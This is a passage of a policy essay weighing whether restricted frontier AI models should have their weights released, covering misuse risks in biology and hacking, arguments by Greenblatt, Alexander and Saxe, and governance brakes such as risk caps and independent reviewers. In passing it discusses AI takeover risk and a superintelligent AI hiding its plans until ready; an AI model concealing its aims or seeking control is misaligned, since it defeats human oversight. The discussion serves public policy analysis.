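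One of his premises was that even the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages, but a year later GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits. The demand for confident evidence is also hard to meet in time if the evidence comes from misuse of weights that nobody can recall. His proposed evaluation would help if someone could refuse a release when the results were bad.

The concern about power does not depend on his estimate of the danger. The Stimson Center argues that restricted access lets a few companies and American agencies decide who benefits from AI. It notes that the US order taking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline followed a public dispute over the military's use of Claude. Officials could use safety controls to punish a company that displeased them, and foreign customers would lose access as a result.

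Relying on hosted models can put some users in personal danger. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) describes a dissident who wants to use AI to plan a protest. If she uses a hosted service, the company can read her requests and a government can demand them. Many people under authoritarian rule also lack the bank card that such services usually require. Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, has trained activists to use AI for investigations, videos and apps.

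These are good reasons to make sure that capable open models exist, but that doesn't require opening every restricted model. The dissident needs a private assistant that can write and plan, and would gain little from the skill that led R's developer to restrict the model. Gladstein acknowledges that models small enough for a phone cannot yet run the personal agents activists need, so a better small model would help the dissident more than the weights of a huge one.

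### Three positions on the default

Ryan Greenblatt, Scott Alexander and Joshua Saxe oppose broad restrictions on open weights, or at least decline to campaign for them, but for different reasons.

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) considers open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that these would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if such models stayed closed and well protected, though he calls the estimate very uncertain. Most of those deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he puts at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths accounts for only 30,000 of the 100,000, so the estimate depends heavily on how far the chance exceeds 0.1% and on the possibility of something deadlier.

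He still thinks the benefits probably outweigh the deaths, because open weights help outside researchers study how to keep AI under control and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other AI dangers at about 20% of humanity, or some 1.6 billion people. Open weights would have to lower this larger risk by only about one part in 16,000 to offset a year of deaths from misuse. But nobody can measure so small an effect, and if open weights raised the risk of takeover by the same amount, they would increase expected deaths from both takeover and misuse.

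One commenter on Greenblatt's essay doubts that the research benefit of open weights is large. The commenter says outside safety researchers had hardly used the full DeepSeek V3 and R1 models and worked mostly with far smaller versions. If so, developers could publish small models, which become dangerous later than large ones, and keep the largest closed without losing much research. Greenblatt says the case for open weights would be much weaker if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

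He does not advocate releasing such models, but he thinks people worried mainly about takeover should not campaign against it. He would consider release harmful if not for its effect on the risk of takeover. He would probably oppose it once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or copy themselves and survive without human help. Anyone who applies his 2025 argument to a new open model has to check whether the model has either capability.

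Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is neutral about open weights and bases his position on how governments behave. He thinks they resist preparing for disasters but react strongly after the first small one, which he calls a "foreshock". He therefore thinks campaigners should press for early action only where the first warning would come too late. A takeover by a superintelligent AI is such a case, because the AI would hide its plans until it was ready. But if that AI were an open model, he expects the closed models ahead of it would provide about six months of warning, provided their developers had learned to control them.

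He does not think hacking requires early action. In his view, criminals would cause some billions of dollars of damage, and governments would then ban open weights long before the internet collapsed. He applies the same argument to biological weapons, since most people who try to use them fail. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects that a few deaths at that earlier stage would provoke a ban.

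Alexander himself raises the good objection that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that none may happen between those two stages. If serious attempts occur once every two years on average and the interval lasts one year, there is a 61% chance that none will occur in that time to serve as a warning. He also expects AI to make attempts more frequent. With two a year, the chance of no warning falls to about 14%.

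A ban after the first attack would also leave every published model in circulation. His plan is safe only if society can withstand the models already public by then. It also requires governments to recognise the warning, but nobody could establish how much open models had contributed to the break-ins of October 2026.

The warning time may also be shorter than he assumes. Mozilla estimates the lag at a little over four months. The forum post *Some thoughts on open-source AI* had earlier described a lag of one or two years as both desirable and the status quo. It proposed that if open models caught up, developers should have to let defenders use a model for some time before publishing its weights.

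Saxe's argument is specific to hacking. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before they release it. Defenders also have more to gain from new tools, because skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation. Saxe expects attackers to avoid monitored hosted models and use open ones instead. He concludes that developers should make their models' best hacking abilities widely available through monitored services.

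He also wants American developers to publish stronger open models. If they don't, he fears, businesses in democracies will run their systems on models that the Chinese government can influence. He considers this a greater danger than the help that open models would give attackers. In any case, he does not believe that the United States and China could cooperate well enough to stop capable models from spreading.

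His case for monitored services is stronger than the rest of his argument. Such services would give the hospitals some of the help they need without giving anyone else R's weights. But repairs under Project Glasswing have been slow, which is evidence against his optimism about defenders. And if skilled attackers can already break into almost anything, publishing R mostly helps unskilled ones, and there may be many more of them.

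The worry about Chinese models is a reason to publish good American ones, but not necessarily ones with the strongest hacking skills. Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model still led the open models overall. An American company could do the same. No one has shown that cooperation with China is impossible, either. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be feasible, because it is in China's interest too. He also doubts that wide access favours defenders in biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a vaccine campaign takes years.

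### Brakes on both ratchets

A brake on one ratchet can push a system toward the other, so each one needs testing in both directions.

| Brake | Drift it checks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on total added risk, measured from a fixed past baseline | Openness | One careless release can use up everyone's allowance |
| A separate decision for each dangerous domain | Both | More testing, and one domain can keep all the weights closed |
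| Loosening by one tier at a time | Openness | Legitimate users wait longer |
| Published reasons | Both, weakly | The reasons may help criminals choose a model |
| A decision-maker who does not profit | Both | It needs expert staff and access to the models |

**The cap** is the only one of these that directly stops small increases from adding up. If the ten developers in the earlier example had shared a cap of 10%, the second release would have exceeded it by taking the total to 10.25% above the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum suggests instead that companies could commit to standards at least as strict as those currently in use, and share information about them. That would restrain a company that wanted weaker standards than its competitors, but the standards in use could still weaken.

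A cap can also become a reason to close everything. If a developer outside the agreement publishes a model that raises the total by 30%, past the cap, every careful developer is over the limit too, including one whose model would help hospitals more than criminals. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends preparing to reduce the total before it becomes unacceptable. A breach should therefore oblige governments to pay for repairs or better screening, and the reviewer should still be able to approve a release that would prevent more harm than it caused.

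**Separate decisions for each domain** work best for hosted services. A developer can relax its hacking filter when open models catch up in hacking and still keep its biology filter. Publishing weights releases all of a model's abilities at once, so the decision has to depend on the most dangerous domain. Developers can try to remove that domain before release. Greenblatt guesses that filtering virology data from training might cut the risk of bioterrorism to a half or a third, but vaccine researchers would also lose that knowledge, and a terrorist could train it back in.

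**Loosening one tier at a time** lets a developer learn from each step while that step can still be reversed. A comment on *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* proposes different thresholds for API access, commercial use and the release of weights, with the strictest test for releasing weights because nobody can undo it. The stages have to be short, since three four-month stages take a year and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 after about five months. The developer also can't learn from a hosted service what people would do after fine-tuning the weights, so it has to test that separately before releasing them.

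If companies publish their reasons, outsiders can notice when a company makes the same exception every time, though this does little unless someone can act on it. To check the drift toward closure, companies must also explain the restrictions they keep, not just those they loosen, and report how many defenders they turned away. Criminals would learn which model to use from a detailed account of why an open model is equal to R, so an institute might publish its conclusion and withhold the methods.

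**A decision-maker who does not profit** from the release decision can make it. Greenblatt says that a company would be acting aggressively if it published a model likely to help amateurs make biological weapons, unless an impartial and legitimate third party, such as an informed and representative citizens' assembly, had made the decision. The third party should be independent of companies that sell access to closed models and of those that sell chips or hosting for open ones.

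Officials who don't profit from a release can still fear being blamed for it. An official who approves R's release may lose her job after one attack, but nobody will hold her responsible for attacks that hospitals could have prevented with R. Governments also have political interests, as the Stimson Center's concerns about the Fable order suggest. The body making these decisions should therefore have its own budget and fixed terms for its members. The law should also require it to estimate each year the harm its approvals allowed and the defensive work its refusals blocked.
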